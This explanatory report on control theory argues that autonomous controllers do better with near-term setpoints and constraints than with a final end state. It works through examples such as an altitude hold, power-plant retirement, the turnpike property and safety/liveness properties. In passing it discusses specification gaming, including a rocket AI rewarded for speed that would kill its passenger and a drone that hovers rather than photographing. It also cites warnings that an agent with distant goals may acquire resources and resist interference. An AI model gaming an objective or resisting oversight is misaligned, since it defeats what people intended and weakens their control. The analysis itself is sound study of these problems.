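# Why autonomous controllers are given near-term target states instead of a final end state

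## The claim and the control vocabulary it needs

An autonomous controller is a device or program, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, that repeatedly measures something in the world and acts on it without a person choosing each action. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomy in robots as the ability to perceive an environment and pursue objectives in it without direct outside guidance. Somebody still has to supply the objectives, and one way to do that is to specify the final state the controlled system should reach.

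For many machines, a final end state is an odd target to specify. Every aircraft ends up parked and every power plant ends up decommissioned (shut down for good and taken apart), but only after the aircraft has finished carrying people and the plant has finished supplying electricity, which is what they are run for. The claim examined here is that a controller should instead get a near-term desired state, such as level flight at 10,000 feet or a certain electrical output, with constraints it must respect on the way, and then get a new one when circumstances change.

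The claim is about what the controller pursues, and the people around it may plan as far ahead as they like. The claim also allows for end states in some settings, such as chess, where the overall goal is any position with the enemy king in checkmate, according to O'Reilly's *Chapter 5. Teaching Your AI Brain What to Do*. Near-term targets can also serve a fixed end. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a method that splits the route to a goal state into short stretches and computes a control rule for each stretch only once the system has reached it. The whole route is provably correct if every stretch is achievable, but some solvable problems have no workable split.

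The essay *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* offers a rival view from the debate about artificial general intelligence. It predicts that AI will converge on systems that take an arbitrary goal as input and steer the future toward it. In the discussion below the essay, a computer engineer objected that engineers avoid such designs in products with real control authority. He wrote that a common self-driving system evaluates the road frame by frame and carries over only a little structured data, such as the estimated speeds of other vehicles. Even if the essay is right, somebody still has to decide whether to give a system that accepts any goal a near-term target like "hold 10,000 feet" or a final state like "end up parked". The same choice arises for the system in a European Patent Office application, *Automated Aircraft System with Goal Driven Action Planning* (2021),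 which identifies a target state and selects a sequence of actions to reach it from the current one.

### Basic terms, on an altitude hold

An altitude hold is the autopilot function that keeps an aircraft at a chosen height. The aircraft is the controlled system, and its state is the list of quantities that, together with future inputs and disturbances, determines how it will behave. The state must include more than height, because one aircraft at 100 feet may be level while another is sinking fast. *Control-Oriented Learning on the Fly* (2017), which simulates a damaged aircraft trying to avoid a crash, uses five quantities: deviation from steady forward speed, vertical speed, pitch rate, pitch angle and altitude. Level flight at 100 feet is then (0, 0, 0, 0, 100).

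An input is anything the controller can set directly. Here the inputs are the engine thrust and the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail that tips the nose up or down. A disturbance is an influence the controller does not choose, such as a gust. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) makes much the same distinction between controllable actions, which an agent chooses, and uncontrollable ones, which the environment performs regardless.

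Feedback means measuring the result and correcting any error. If the altimeter reads 9,940 feet and the target is 10,000, the controller raises the nose a little, whether a gust or a poor model of the wing caused the 60-foot error. Open-loop control makes no such correction. O'Reilly's *Chapter 1. Sometimes Machines Make Bad Decisions* gives the example of a valve that inflates party balloons using only the ideal gas law, which works as long as the equation covers everything that affects the balloon.

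The 10,000 feet is a setpoint, a single target value. Engineers often give a controller a trajectory to follow instead, which is a succession of states over time. On a climb from 8,000 feet at 500 feet a minute, the target altitude rises for four minutes and then holds. In more complex systems, one component's output becomes another's target. In the small drone that Gammelli and colleagues describe, a map of the surroundings refreshes about twice a second and a planner produces trajectories about ten times a second. A flight controller tracks them at around 200 steps a second, so it gets a new trajectory about every twenty steps.

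A constraint is a limit that must hold at every moment, whatever the target. Because steep angles are unsafe, the damaged aircraft must keep its pitch angle between −40 and 40 degrees, even though its controller starts with no knowledge of how the aircraft will respond. Engineers sometimes place the limit outside the controller. The engineer who objected to *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* had looked at a tankless water heater in which a microcontroller runs the heating element and a thermal fuse guards against the microcontroller leaving it on.

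How far these terms apply beyond such machines is open to dispute. *Out of Control* (2025) argues that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, needs formal control theory. It also reports the objection that large language models have billions of parameters and behave too irregularly for anyone to model them this way. It replies that control theory offers ways of handling uncertainty and complexity, and that many practical control algorithms run in real time. This defends the method in general but doesn't give a language model an equivalent of the aircraft's list of five numbers, so "state" has a much looser meaning for AI agents.

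### What a control objective adds up

An objective turns a whole run into one number. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) follows the standard formulation, in which time moves in steps and each state depends on the one before:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

Here x is the state, u the input, w the disturbance and k the number of the step. The controller looks for inputs that make the following cost small over n steps:

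J = E[ c(x₀, u₀, w₀) + c(x₁, u₁, w₁) + … + c(xₙ₋₁, uₙ₋₁, wₙ₋₁) + g(xₙ) ]

The function c is the stage cost, which the run incurs at every step. The function g is the terminal cost, which depends only on where the run ends, and E takes the average over possible disturbances. Constraints stand apart from the sum and exclude some inputs or states altogether. A final-state goal sets every stage cost to zero, which leaves

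J = E[ g(xₙ) ]

Suppose an altitude hold has a setpoint of 10,000 feet, and cost is the squared error in hundreds of feet. One aircraft stays at 10,000 feet for all four readings, while another is at 10,000, 10,300, 9,600 and 10,000 feet. With stage costs, which are added up over every reading, the first aircraft scores 0 and the second scores 0 + 9 + 16 + 0 = 25. With a final-state goal, both score 0 because only the last reading counts.

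Formally, a terminal cost can still reproduce the whole sum of stage costs if the designer adds a running total of them to the state. But that "final state" then contains a record of the costs along the way, while "parked" and "decommissioned" describe only the machine's condition. A designer can also convert in the other direction. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* notes that a designer can drop the requirement that a run end in some goal set and put a measure of distance to that set into the stage costs. The controller then gets some guidance at each step, provided somebody has found a sensible measure of distance.

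The missing terms can matter even when the end state is close. *LePlanner* (2026) studies a controller that plans with a learned model of its environment. Its original objective scored only the predicted distance from the goal at the end of the plan. The controller used receding-horizon control, which means it planned a fixed time ahead, carried out only the beginning of the plan, and then planned again. Each new plan moved the deadline back, so the controller could keep approaching the goal without ever arriving. Even when the goal was one planning block away, the predicted distance reached its minimum only at block five. A revised objective that rewarded reaching the goal and staying there moved the minimum to block one. The problems caused by a goal being final are therefore different from those caused by it being far away.

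### Goals that finish and goals that do not

*What Is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) gives a vehicle's destination and a room's heating temperature as examples of goal states that a user might request. The destination no longer needs to be pursued once the vehicle arrives, but the heater has to keep working after the room is warm to maintain the temperature.

The destination is an achievement goal, which the controller drops once it is reached. The temperature is a maintenance goal. *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2010) sets out how software agents should handle both (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, a common agent design). An agent keeps an achievement goal until it reaches the state or finds it unreachable. It keeps a maintenance goal even while the condition is true, possibly for ever, and adopts an achievement goal to restore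 or preserve the condition when it fails or looks likely to fail.

Their example is a team of three robots searching for survivors of an air crash. One of them, Alpha, has a standing goal of staying adequately charged. With 30 minutes of battery left and at least 15 minutes of travel to its search area, it goes to recharge and then resumes the search. Alpha is already following a series of near-term targets that was not derived from a final state. *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) later set out in detail how an agent drops, aborts, suspends and resumes its goals.

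An invariant is stricter than a maintenance goal because it must never be violated, even briefly. An altitude hold can include both, along with an achievement goal. Reaching 10,000 feet is an achievement goal. Staying there is a maintenance goal, since gusts will push the aircraft off that altitude and the controller will bring it back. The pitch limit is an invariant, so reaching 60 degrees violates it even if the aircraft then returns to 35. Usage varies, and *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, applies "maintenance goal" to whatever must be true in every state the agent passes through, which this report calls an invariant.

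Sifakis explains that a controller needs invariants to prevent bad outcomes and achievement goals, which he calls transient, to ensure progress. Invariants are not enough alone, since an aircraft that never leaves the hangar stays within every limit, and achievement goals do not guarantee safety. He also distinguishes an agent's goals from its mission, the overall purpose they serve, and notes that the goals can change while the mission stays the same. A power plant's mission of supplying electricity resembles a maintenance goal and has no final state.

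### Four lengths of time

"Long-term" can mean at least four things in a controller. The table shows each one for a building's heating system with a hot-water tank, using illustrative numbers.

| Length of time | Meaning | Heating system |
|---|---|---|
| Objective horizon | How far ahead outcomes still count in what the controller is trying to achieve | 24 hours of comfort and fuel cost |
| Planning horizon | How far ahead the controller predicts when it chooses an action | 2 hours |
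| Time in operation | How long the system stays in service | 15 years |
| Training credit | The span over which training credits an action with later reward | Weight halves about every 68 minutes |

The controller in the last row predicts two hours ahead and relies on a learned estimate of what a tank of hot water will be worth after that. Training such an estimate commonly involves a discount factor, a number below one that reduces the weight of a reward with each step of delay. At 0.95 per five-minute step, the weight halves after about 13.5 steps, or 68 minutes.

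Suppose that heating the tank at 2 a.m., when electricity is cheap, would save money at 6 p.m. The saving falls within the 24-hour objective, but it is beyond the planner's lookahead, and in training a reward 192 steps away carries a weight of about 0.00005. The controller will therefore probably leave the tank cold, and its fifteen-year service life doesn't change this. The label "one-day horizon" describes the controller's objective correctly but is a poor guide to its behaviour.

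*Addressing Terminal Constraints in Data-Driven Demand Response Scheduling* (2026) examines production scheduling at an air separation plant, which splits air into its component gases and can shift production toward hours of cheap electricity. Each scheduling episode lasts 72 hours and must end with a required amount of product in storage. The method divides the episode into 16 periods of about four and a half hours and the storage tank into 40 levels, which gives 600 possible subgoals when the opening period is excluded. A lower-level controller handles column temperatures and impurities, which change faster. In pilot tests, coarser grids met the storage requirement less reliably. The end state is a real requirement, but it applies to a three-day schedule at a factory that would normally run for years.

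The kind of goal also affects how far ahead a controller has to look. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) treats planning as a search for actions that avoid a state labelled "Bad" and eventually reach one labelled "Target", whatever the environment does. It notes that exploring a limited distance from the current state may be enough to avoid bad states.

### Three arguments for the claim

The argument from specification is that a final state leaves out most of what people want from the run, which allows what CSIRO's *AI Alignment* calls specification gaming, or meeting a measurable objective while defeating the purpose of the task. The argument from relevance is that a distant goal barely helps a controller choose its next action, because many actions today are compatible with it. The argument from incentives is that a distant goal gives a capable agent more reason to take the pre-emptive steps that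 *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* warns of, such as acquiring resources and defending itself against interference.

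## What a final state leaves unsaid

The argument from specification has four premises. Good and bad runs can end in the same state, so the end state alone cannot rank them. The machine may already be in that state, or may reach it fastest by doing nothing useful. People value things that happen along the way, such as passengers carried and power supplied. Finally, the goal does not constrain anything it does not mention. If these premises hold, the objective has to include something about the path.

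### Same end, different runs

Suppose an airline buys two identical aircraft in 2000 and parks both permanently at the same airfield in 2025. The first made four flights a day, 300 days a year, with 150 passengers on each, carrying 4.5 million people in total. The second never left the airfield. If the terminal cost g is 0 for a parked aircraft and 1 for anything else, both score 0. An aircraft that crashed in 2010 scores 1, so the goal distinguishes some outcomes, but it gives 25 years of service and 25 years of idleness the same score. A more detailed description of the end state could even favor the idle aircraft, because the main physical difference between the two is that the useful one has more wear.

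The idle aircraft also meets the goal from the day of delivery. Since both aircraft score the same, any small extra consideration can decide between them, and the obvious ones (fuel, maintenance, accident risk) all count against flying. Requiring at least one flight before parking would not help much, because a single circuit of the airfield would meet that requirement.

*Optimal Retirement of European Fossil Fuel Power Plants* (Rhoden, 2026) models 850 plants in 32 countries with a combined capacity of 230.1 gigawatts. Every five years from 2025 to 2045, each plant's owner either keeps it running or closes it for good. A plant's state combines one of three carbon prices (what the owner pays per tonne of CO₂ emitted) with one of twelve age bands. A single retired state, which no plant can leave, brings the total to 37 states.

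Keeping a plant open earns five years of electricity sales, minus fuel, carbon and maintenance. Closing it costs the decommissioning bill minus the scrap value, which for hard coal comes to 180,000 euros per megawatt of capacity. Every plant closes by 2049 at the latest, so, as Rhoden points out, keeping one open only delays this bill.

If the objective contained only the closure, every policy would cost 180,000 euros per megawatt without discounting, and the owner would have no reason to prefer any of them. At the model's discount rate of 5% a year, closing in 25 years would cost only about 53,000 euros per megawatt in today's terms, so the best policy would be to wait as long as possible. If the designer instead asked for the retired state as early as possible, every plant would close in 2025. None of these results depends on whether the plant supplies any electricity before it closes.

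The policies differ in their earnings along the way. A hard coal plant sells a megawatt-hour for 80 euros and burns 11.60 euros of fuel to produce it. With carbon at 80 euros a tonne, the emissions cost about another 69 euros, and the owner loses about a euro before paying for maintenance. With carbon at 40 euros, the owner makes about 34 euros before maintenance. Immediate closure becomes the better choice at an average carbon price of 44.9 euros a tonne for natural gas, 46.9 for hard coal and 68.2 for lignite (brown coal).

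These thresholds are about a tenth higher than they would be if owners knew the future price. Closing is irreversible and the price might fall, so owners do better to wait a little longer. At 45 euros, the owner of a typical hard coal plant would close it if the price were certain to stay there, but would keep it open if the price could change.

At an average carbon price of 30 euros, 5% of the fleet's capacity closes in the first five years and 65.7% is still running in 2049. At 50 euros, 75.8% closes in the first five years, and at 80 euros all of it does. Running the whole fleet until 2049 and closing it all at the start both end with 850 retired plants, but the first would emit 5,651 million tonnes of CO₂ and the second none.

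Rhoden presents the model as exploratory, not as a forecast. It holds the electricity price fixed however many plants close, and it leaves out payments for being available in a shortage. The second omission matters for the oil plants, which produce only about 3% of what they could and in reality earn much of their income from shortages. In the model, they close immediately even with no carbon price. An objective that counts what happens along the way can therefore still leave out something important.

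The owners in the model look up to 25 years ahead and have no near-term target, yet their objective can still rank policies because it includes earnings in every period. The specification argument therefore supports including stage costs in the objective, but it does not show that the objective has to be short-term.

### The fastest way to the station

An omission does harm when another part of the objective favours the bad route. Otherwise, a controller that is indifferent between two routes may happen to take the good one. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives a small example in *Goal completion*. An AI has to take a passenger by rocket along a line of squares to a space station. Each turn it chooses a whole-number acceleration from −3 to 3, and the trip ends when the rocket is at the station with zero velocity. The stated reward is −1 for every turn until then, so the AI does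 best by arriving as soon as it can.

However, an acceleration of 3 in either direction kills the passenger, and an acceleration of 2 is uncomfortable. Armstrong's "true reward" subtracts 1,000 points for the death and 10 for each uncomfortable turn, in addition to the one point subtracted every turn. The table applies his rules to a station 300 squares away. In each trip the rocket speeds up and then slows down at a single rate, coasting for one turn where the distance requires it.

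| Acceleration used | Turns | Stated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (lethal) | 20 | −20 | −1,020 |
| 2 (uncomfortable) | 25 | −25 | −265 |
| 1 (comfortable) | 35 | −35 | −35 |

The stated reward ranks the three trips in exactly the wrong order. If the reward depended only on the final state and not on speed, all three would score the same.

A more careful end state solves part of this problem. The rocket's state consists of its position, its velocity, whether the passenger is alive, and whether a pair of dice is still attached to the windshield. A designer could therefore require the rocket to arrive at rest with the passenger alive, which rules out the lethal trip. But the AI would then prefer the uncomfortable trip to the comfortable one, because no variable represents discomfort, so both trips end in the same state.

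Armstrong proposes having the AI infer the missing parts of the goal by watching human pilots, who only ever accelerate by 1. The AI can work out that an acceleration of 3 would be quicker but would kill the passenger. Since the pilots avoid it, the death probably carries a penalty. They also avoid accelerations of 2, which change nothing in the state, so something about the acceleration itself must be bad. In every trip the AI sees, the passenger stays alive and the dice stay attached, yet it somehow has to conclude that the passenger's survival matters enormously and that the dice don't matter at all.

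An AI that watches people to learn what a stated goal leaves out can also pick up their habits. A commenter on the post asked about pilots who spend ten turns going through a paper checklist before they set off. An AI that learned from them might sit still for ten turns, which the commenter called artificial superstition.

Armstrong points out that if the station is far enough away, the lethal trip again scores highest, even under the true reward. Covering S squares takes about 2√S turns on the comfortable trip and about 2√(S/3) on the lethal one. Beyond roughly 1.4 million squares, the lethal trip saves more than 1,000 turns, which outweighs the penalty for killing the passenger. The problem doesn't arise in Armstrong's example because he keeps the station within 250,000 squares. A constraint that the passenger must stay alive would work at any distance, because no amount of saved time could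 offset breaking it.

Engineers combine destinations with constraints in this way. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* describes the requirements on a driverless car in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition in which cars had to follow traffic rules while passing a series of checkpoints. The goal is to eventually reach the checkpoint, but the car must also follow rules throughout the drive, such as never touching an obstacle and never exceeding the limit in a reduced-speed zone.

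Constraints cover harms that somebody thought to list. They do much less to account for value produced before the final state, since an aircraft that never leaves the airfield fully satisfies the goal "end up parked and never crash".

### What an observer can check

Computer scientists have worked out precisely how little the word "eventually" requires of a system. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the run stops. They define a property as the set of runs that satisfy some requirement.

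A safety property prohibits a bad event. If a run violates it, there is an identifiable moment after which no continuation could put things right. Invariants such as the damaged aircraft's pitch limit are safety properties. A liveness property requires a good event, and its defining feature is that it is never too late for that event to happen. In symbols, where αβ means the finite run α followed by the continuation β:

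P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite opening α such that αβ is outside P for every β.

P is a liveness property if, for every finite opening α, there is some β such that αβ is in P.

"Eventually parked" is a liveness property. However long an aircraft has circled, it has not violated the property, because it might still land. The definition allows any sequence of states as a continuation, including physically impossible ones, so even a crash does not violate it. An engineer with a model of the aircraft would consider only the possible continuations, and would conclude that the aircraft had failed once none of them ended with it parked.

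In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) study what an observer can conclude from the part of a run seen so far. They use a logic in which the verdict on a property is "true" if every continuation satisfies it, "false" if none does, and "unknown" otherwise. For "eventually parked", the verdict can go from unknown to true but can never become false. If the aircraft starts at the stand, the verdict is true at the first observation, before the engines start, and no later event can change it.

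"Ends up parked" could also mean parked for good, not just parked at some point. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* calls this kind of requirement stability, meaning that from some moment on, the condition holds for the rest of the run. Under this reading, the aircraft doesn't succeed the instant it reaches the stand, because it may still leave. But then no finite observation can confirm the goal either. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) uses the term co-liveness for properties that can never be definitively confirmed in this way. The table compares several requirements on an aircraft.

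| Requirement | Can a finite observation confirm it? | Can a finite observation refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parked at some point | Yes | No |
| Parked for good from some point on | No | No |
| Parked again and again, for ever | No | No |
| Parked at some point before 22:00 today | Yes | Yes |
| Pitch angle never beyond 40 degrees | No | Yes |

The fourth row differs because it has a deadline. An aircraft still in the air at 22:00 has failed. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observes that a requirement that something good eventually happen is a standard liveness property, while a requirement that it happen within a set time behaves much more like a safety property. The reason he gives is that time always advances.

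A deadline lets people check whether a controller has reached its final state, but it doesn't ensure that the controller does anything useful first. An aircraft that stays at the stand all day meets a requirement to be parked before 22:00, and a plant that closes this afternoon meets a requirement to close by 2049. The deadline has to apply to something people want, such as carrying 400 passengers today.

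That is also true when the objective is a quantity, which can rank runs rather than only sort them into two groups as a yes-or-no property does. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) extends the distinction to quantities measured along a run. A quantity is safe if finitely many observations are always enough to reject a false claim that it reaches a given level. It is live if, for some level, no finite number of observations is enough to reject the claim. The total number of passengers an aircraft will ever carry is live if there is no limit on how long it may fly. Nobody can refute the prediction that an idle aircraft will carry a million people, because it might start next year. A prediction about the number carried by tonight can be checked tonight, so a near-term target has an advantage here even over a long-term objective that values the right thing.

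Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "fly level until you land" requires that the aircraft do nothing except fly level before it lands, which is the safety part, and that it eventually land, which is the liveness part. An aircraft could satisfy the safety part alone by flying level forever, or the liveness part alone by flying loops before landing. A goal of ending up parked has only a liveness part, with no safety part to specify how the aircraft should fly.

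### The drone that must always eventually land

*Synthesis of Run-To-Completion Controllers for Discrete Event Systems* (Abd Alrahman, Braberman and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which such a goal goes wrong twice. A drone must photograph two locations. Its controller can make it take off, fly to a location, take a picture, switch to economy mode or land. The environment determines when the drone arrives and when low and critical battery alerts occur.

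The drone must follow four safety rules. It may land only after photographing both locations or receiving a critical battery alert. It may photograph a location only while it is there. After a low battery alert, it must switch to economy mode before doing anything else except landing, and after a critical alert, it must land before doing anything else. The liveness goal is that the drone always eventually lands, however many times it has taken off.

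No controller can guarantee all this. In the standard version of the problem, the environment acts first whenever both it and the controller could act, so it can produce endless battery alerts that keep the controller from ever landing the drone. Yet an observer could never say that the drone has violated its goal, because the alerts might stop and the drone might land next.

The researchers then assume that at most one alert of each kind can occur between consecutive orders to fly somewhere. Controllers that meet the specification now exist, but they make the drone take off and hover until its battery runs down and the critical alert permits it to land. The drone obeys all four rules and lands every time without ever taking a picture.

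Abd Alrahman and colleagues attribute the problem to the assumptions about the environment. They show that it disappears if alerts can occur only once, and only after an order to fly to a location. Their more general solution lets the controller and the environment each finish a sequence of actions without the other interrupting forever. This is a fair diagnosis of the endless alerts, which no real battery would produce, but the hovering also occurs because nothing in the specification requires a picture. The survey appears only as a condition on landing, and that condition has an exception for an empty battery.

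*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* describes a robot with a more balanced specification, which covers both its work and its parking. The robot moves among six regions and has to keep visiting one of them. Parking is not the purpose of the run but a response to a signal, and whenever the robot gets that signal, it must eventually go to another region that serves as the parking place.

### Putting the history into the state

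A defender of final-state goals can answer that all these examples use too small a state. If the state includes a record of everything that has happened, then two runs that differ anywhere also differ at the end. Write the enlarged state after k steps as

hₖ = (x₀, u₀, x₁, u₁, …, xₖ)

where x is the ordinary state and u the input, as before. Any score F for the whole run is now a function of the last enlarged state alone, because hₙ contains everything that F needs:

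J = E[ F(x₀, u₀, …, xₙ) ] = E[ g(hₙ) ]

This works for any ranking of histories, so the reply is formally correct, but it requires a much larger state. The rocket has seven possible accelerations each turn, so after 35 turns there are 7³⁵, or about 4 × 10²⁹, possible records. Rhoden's model avoids this growth because each owner's best choice depends only on the current carbon price, the plant's age and the date.

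As with stage costs, a designer can usually add a few running totals to the state in place of the full record. For the rocket, let T be the number of turns taken, D the number of uncomfortable turns, and K equal 1 if the passenger has died and 0 otherwise. The final reward is then

−(T + 10D + 1,000K)

For the station 300 squares away, this gives −1,020, −265 and −35, which is the right order. The order is right because the designer decided to count uncomfortable turns and set a penalty for them, which the original goal left out. The new "final state" amounts to being at the station, at rest, after a 35-turn trip with no death and no rough acceleration, which is a description of the trip. In the same way, "parked after carrying 4.5 million passengers" distinguishes the two aircraft only through the part about flying. Anyone who makes this reply keeps the form of a final-state goal but gives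 up the claim that the end state is enough.

It also makes the idea of a final-state goal so broad that it excludes nothing. Debates about advanced AI have run into the same problem with utility functions, which assign a number to each possible outcome. An agent counts as coherent if its choices are consistent with maximising some utility function. But AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates its actual history above every other. By that standard, an aircraft that circles until it runs out of fuel is successfully pursuing a final state whose record includes exactly that flight.

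The argument has content only if it restricts what the goal may refer to. The essay *Consequentialism & corrigibility* separates preferences over future states of the world from all other preferences. It originally called the second group preferences over trajectories, but the author changed the wording because it confused readers. One commenter thought the distinction was getting at something but was broken. Another objected that preferences over trajectories are still preferences about consequences in the physical world. That is right, and the specification argument can accept it, because a consequence of flying such as carrying passengers happens before the final state.

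A version of the reply that is harder to answer needs no artificial record, because events leave physical traces anyway. The 5,651 million tonnes of CO₂ at stake in the retirement model would not change the condition of the retired plants, but much of it would be in the atmosphere in 2049. A goal that covers the final state of the whole world could therefore distinguish the two policies. This weakens the first premise, which is strongest when "final state" means the condition of one machine.

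But the designer would still have to specify which traces count and how much. Some of what people value, such as a comfortable flight or a warm house on a winter evening, leaves hardly any trace. Traces can also be misleading. If an airline judges its crews by the logbook, they can make the logbook look better without flying any better.

Restricted goals of this sort are already in use. In a discussion of Rohin Shah's essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, a commenter notes that coherence alone does not show that an agent cares about outcomes. Developers may still train an agent to care about them, and the commenter says they already do, especially in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model is typically rewarded when its final answer passes an automatic check. If the check covers only that answer, two attempts with the same answer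 earn the same reward, however the model reached it.

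## How little the far end says about the next action

A final state that specifies everything important can still be of little help in choosing the next action. Predictions get worse further ahead, so a plan made today for the last hour of a long run is partly guesswork. Even with perfect predictions, a requirement on the final state often barely affects the best action now.

### Errors that build up

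Suppose an aircraft flies to an airfield 1,000 km away with a compass that reads 1 degree wrong. If the pilot sets a heading at the start and never corrects it, the aircraft drifts sideways by about 17 metres per kilometre and misses the airfield by about 17 km. If the pilot measures the aircraft's position every 10 km and aims at the airfield again, the miss is only about 0.17 km, because each correction makes up for the earlier drift and leaves only the error from the last 10 km.

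A pilot who always aims straight at the airfield strays about 6.5 km from the direct line, roughly 630 km into the flight. While the airfield is far away, a few kilometres of drift barely change the direction to it, so the pilot makes only slight corrections. A pilot who aims at the point on the line 10 km ahead stays within about 0.17 km of the line throughout. Both arrive equally close to the airfield, so the nearer targets are useful only if the path matters, for example because there are mountains on either side.

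Some errors grow much faster than this. One of the examples that Grüne (2021) uses in *Dissipativity and optimal control* is a system whose state doubles at every step unless the controller intervenes:

xₖ₊₁ = 2xₖ + uₖ

The state must stay between −2 and 2. If the designer thinks it starts at exactly 0, the obvious fixed plan is to do nothing, but if it actually starts at 0.001, it passes 2 at the eleventh step. If the controller instead measures the state at every step, with errors of up to 0.001, and sets u to minus twice the measured value, the state stays within 0.002 of zero for as long as the controller runs.

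Gammelli and colleagues point out that a fixed plan would do as well as feedback if the model and measurements were perfect and there were no disturbances. In their example, wind pushes a robot off its path across a grid. A fixed list of moves then no longer leads to the goal, but a rule that assigns an action to every square still does. Such rules take more computation, so a common compromise is to plan one trajectory and correct departures from it with feedback.

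### How a final requirement fades

Now suppose the predictions are perfect. Let x be an aircraft's distance from its altitude setpoint and u the change in height over one step, both in hundreds of feet:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ

Each step adds a penalty of x² + u², which grows with distance from the setpoint and with how quickly the height changes. The run ends with a terminal penalty of qx², where the designer chooses the weight q. A large q heavily penalizes finishing away from the setpoint.

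To see how q affects earlier actions, work backwards from the end. Let pⱼx² be the lowest possible cost of the last j steps, including the terminal cost, so that p₀ = q. With j steps left, the controller chooses u to minimise

x² + u² + pⱼ₋₁(x + u)²

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives 2u + 2pⱼ₋₁(x + u) = 0, and therefore

u = −Kⱼx, where Kⱼ = pⱼ₋₁ / (1 + pⱼ₋₁)

Substituting this u back into the cost gives pⱼ = 1 + Kⱼ, which the next calculation uses. Kⱼ is the feedback gain, the fraction of the error that the controller removes in the next step.

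| Steps left | Gain if q = 0 | Gain if q = 100 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.666 | 0.166 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.615 | 0.619 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.0005 |

With one step left and q = 0, the controller does nothing, because moving is penalized and the final height is not. With q = 100, it removes 99% of the error. The gain always lies between 0 and 1, so p₁ lies between 1 and 2 for any q from zero to infinity. Each further step from the end divides the difference between the two columns by a factor that approaches 6.9, and ten steps from the end the difference is less than one ten-millionth. Both columns approach 0.618, which is the gain for a run that never ends.

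Gammelli and colleagues give the same recursion for systems with many state variables, using matrices in place of p and K. Under standard conditions, the gains again settle at fixed values regardless of the terminal weight. If the run is long enough, engineers commonly use the settled gain from the start.

This is a rather easy test, though, because the terminal cost and the stage costs favour the same height. A harder one is to keep the setpoint at 10,000 feet but require the aircraft to be on the ground at the end. Let each step last ten minutes. Setting the derivative of the total cost with respect to each height to zero gives

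xₖ₊₁ = 3xₖ − xₖ₋₁

If an aircraft starts at the setpoint, its distances from the setpoint at successive steps are in the proportions 0, 1, 3, 8, 21, 55 and so on. If it starts with one step left, it has to descend the full 10,000 feet in that step. If it starts with two steps left, it should descend a third of that in the first step, and with three, an eighth.

| Time until landing | Best descent over the next ten minutes |
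|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10,000 feet |
| 20 minutes | 3,333 feet |
| 30 minutes | 1,250 feet |
| 50 minutes | 182 feet |
| 100 minutes | 1.5 feet |
| 200 minutes | 0.0001 feet |

Landing is mandatory in every row, but with 100 minutes left, that requirement accounts for only a foot and a half of descent in the next action.

### The turnpike property

If the aircraft also starts on the ground and the flight lasts 100 minutes, its best heights at ten-minute intervals are 0, 6,179, 8,537, 9,431, 9,756 and 9,837 feet, and it then descends through the same heights in reverse. On a 200-minute flight, it comes within about 1.3 feet of the 10,000-foot setpoint at the midpoint. A longer flight mostly adds time near 10,000 feet and hardly changes the climb or the descent.

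This is an example of the turnpike property. Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, trace the name to a 1958 book by the economists Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow. If a journey is long enough, it is faster to drive out of the way to a turnpike (a fast toll road), stay on it for most of the distance, and leave it near the destination. In control, the turnpike is the best steady operating point. For any given distance from that point, the best run spends only a limited time further away, and that limit doesn't depend on how long the run lasts.

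Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, prove a stronger version for linear systems with quadratic costs and fixed starting and final states. If the run lasts from time 0 to time T, and x̄ is the best steady state, then for all sufficiently long runs

|x(t) − x̄| ≤ C(|x(0) − x̄| + |x(T) − x̄|)(e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t)))

The constants C and ν do not depend on the starting state, the final state or the length of the run. The term e^(−νt) shrinks as the run goes on, and e^(−ν(T−t)) is tiny until near the end. The same bound holds for the inputs.

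The steady point is the most efficient state that the controller can hold. Finding it is a much simpler problem that does not depend on the start, the end or the length of the run. Somebody could therefore work out that 10,000 feet is the right height to hold without knowing when the aircraft will land.

Grüne discusses an investment model in which an investment of x returns 5x^0.34 one period later, and the investor spends whatever they don't reinvest. The objective adds up the logarithm of spending in each period, so money left at the end has no value and the best plan finishes with almost nothing invested. The best share of the return to reinvest is essentially zero in the last period, 25.4% in the one before, and 31.3%, 33.1% and 33.7% in the three before that, approaching 34% further from the end. With five periods to go before winding up the company, the investor should therefore reinvest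 almost the same share as if it were going to last forever.

### Dissipativity and controllability

The usual proof of the turnpike property needs two conditions. Strict dissipativity means that operating away from the steady point always wastes something that the run cannot recover. Formally, there must be a function λ, which assigns each state an amount of stored "energy", such that

λ(xₖ₊₁) ≤ λ(xₖ) + c(xₖ, uₖ) − c(x̄, ū) − α(|xₖ − x̄|)

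Here c is the stage cost, ū is the input that holds the system at x̄, and α is a loss that grows with distance from x̄. A run can have a lower stage cost than steady operation for a while, but only by reducing the stored quantity λ. This cannot continue indefinitely because λ must have a lower limit.

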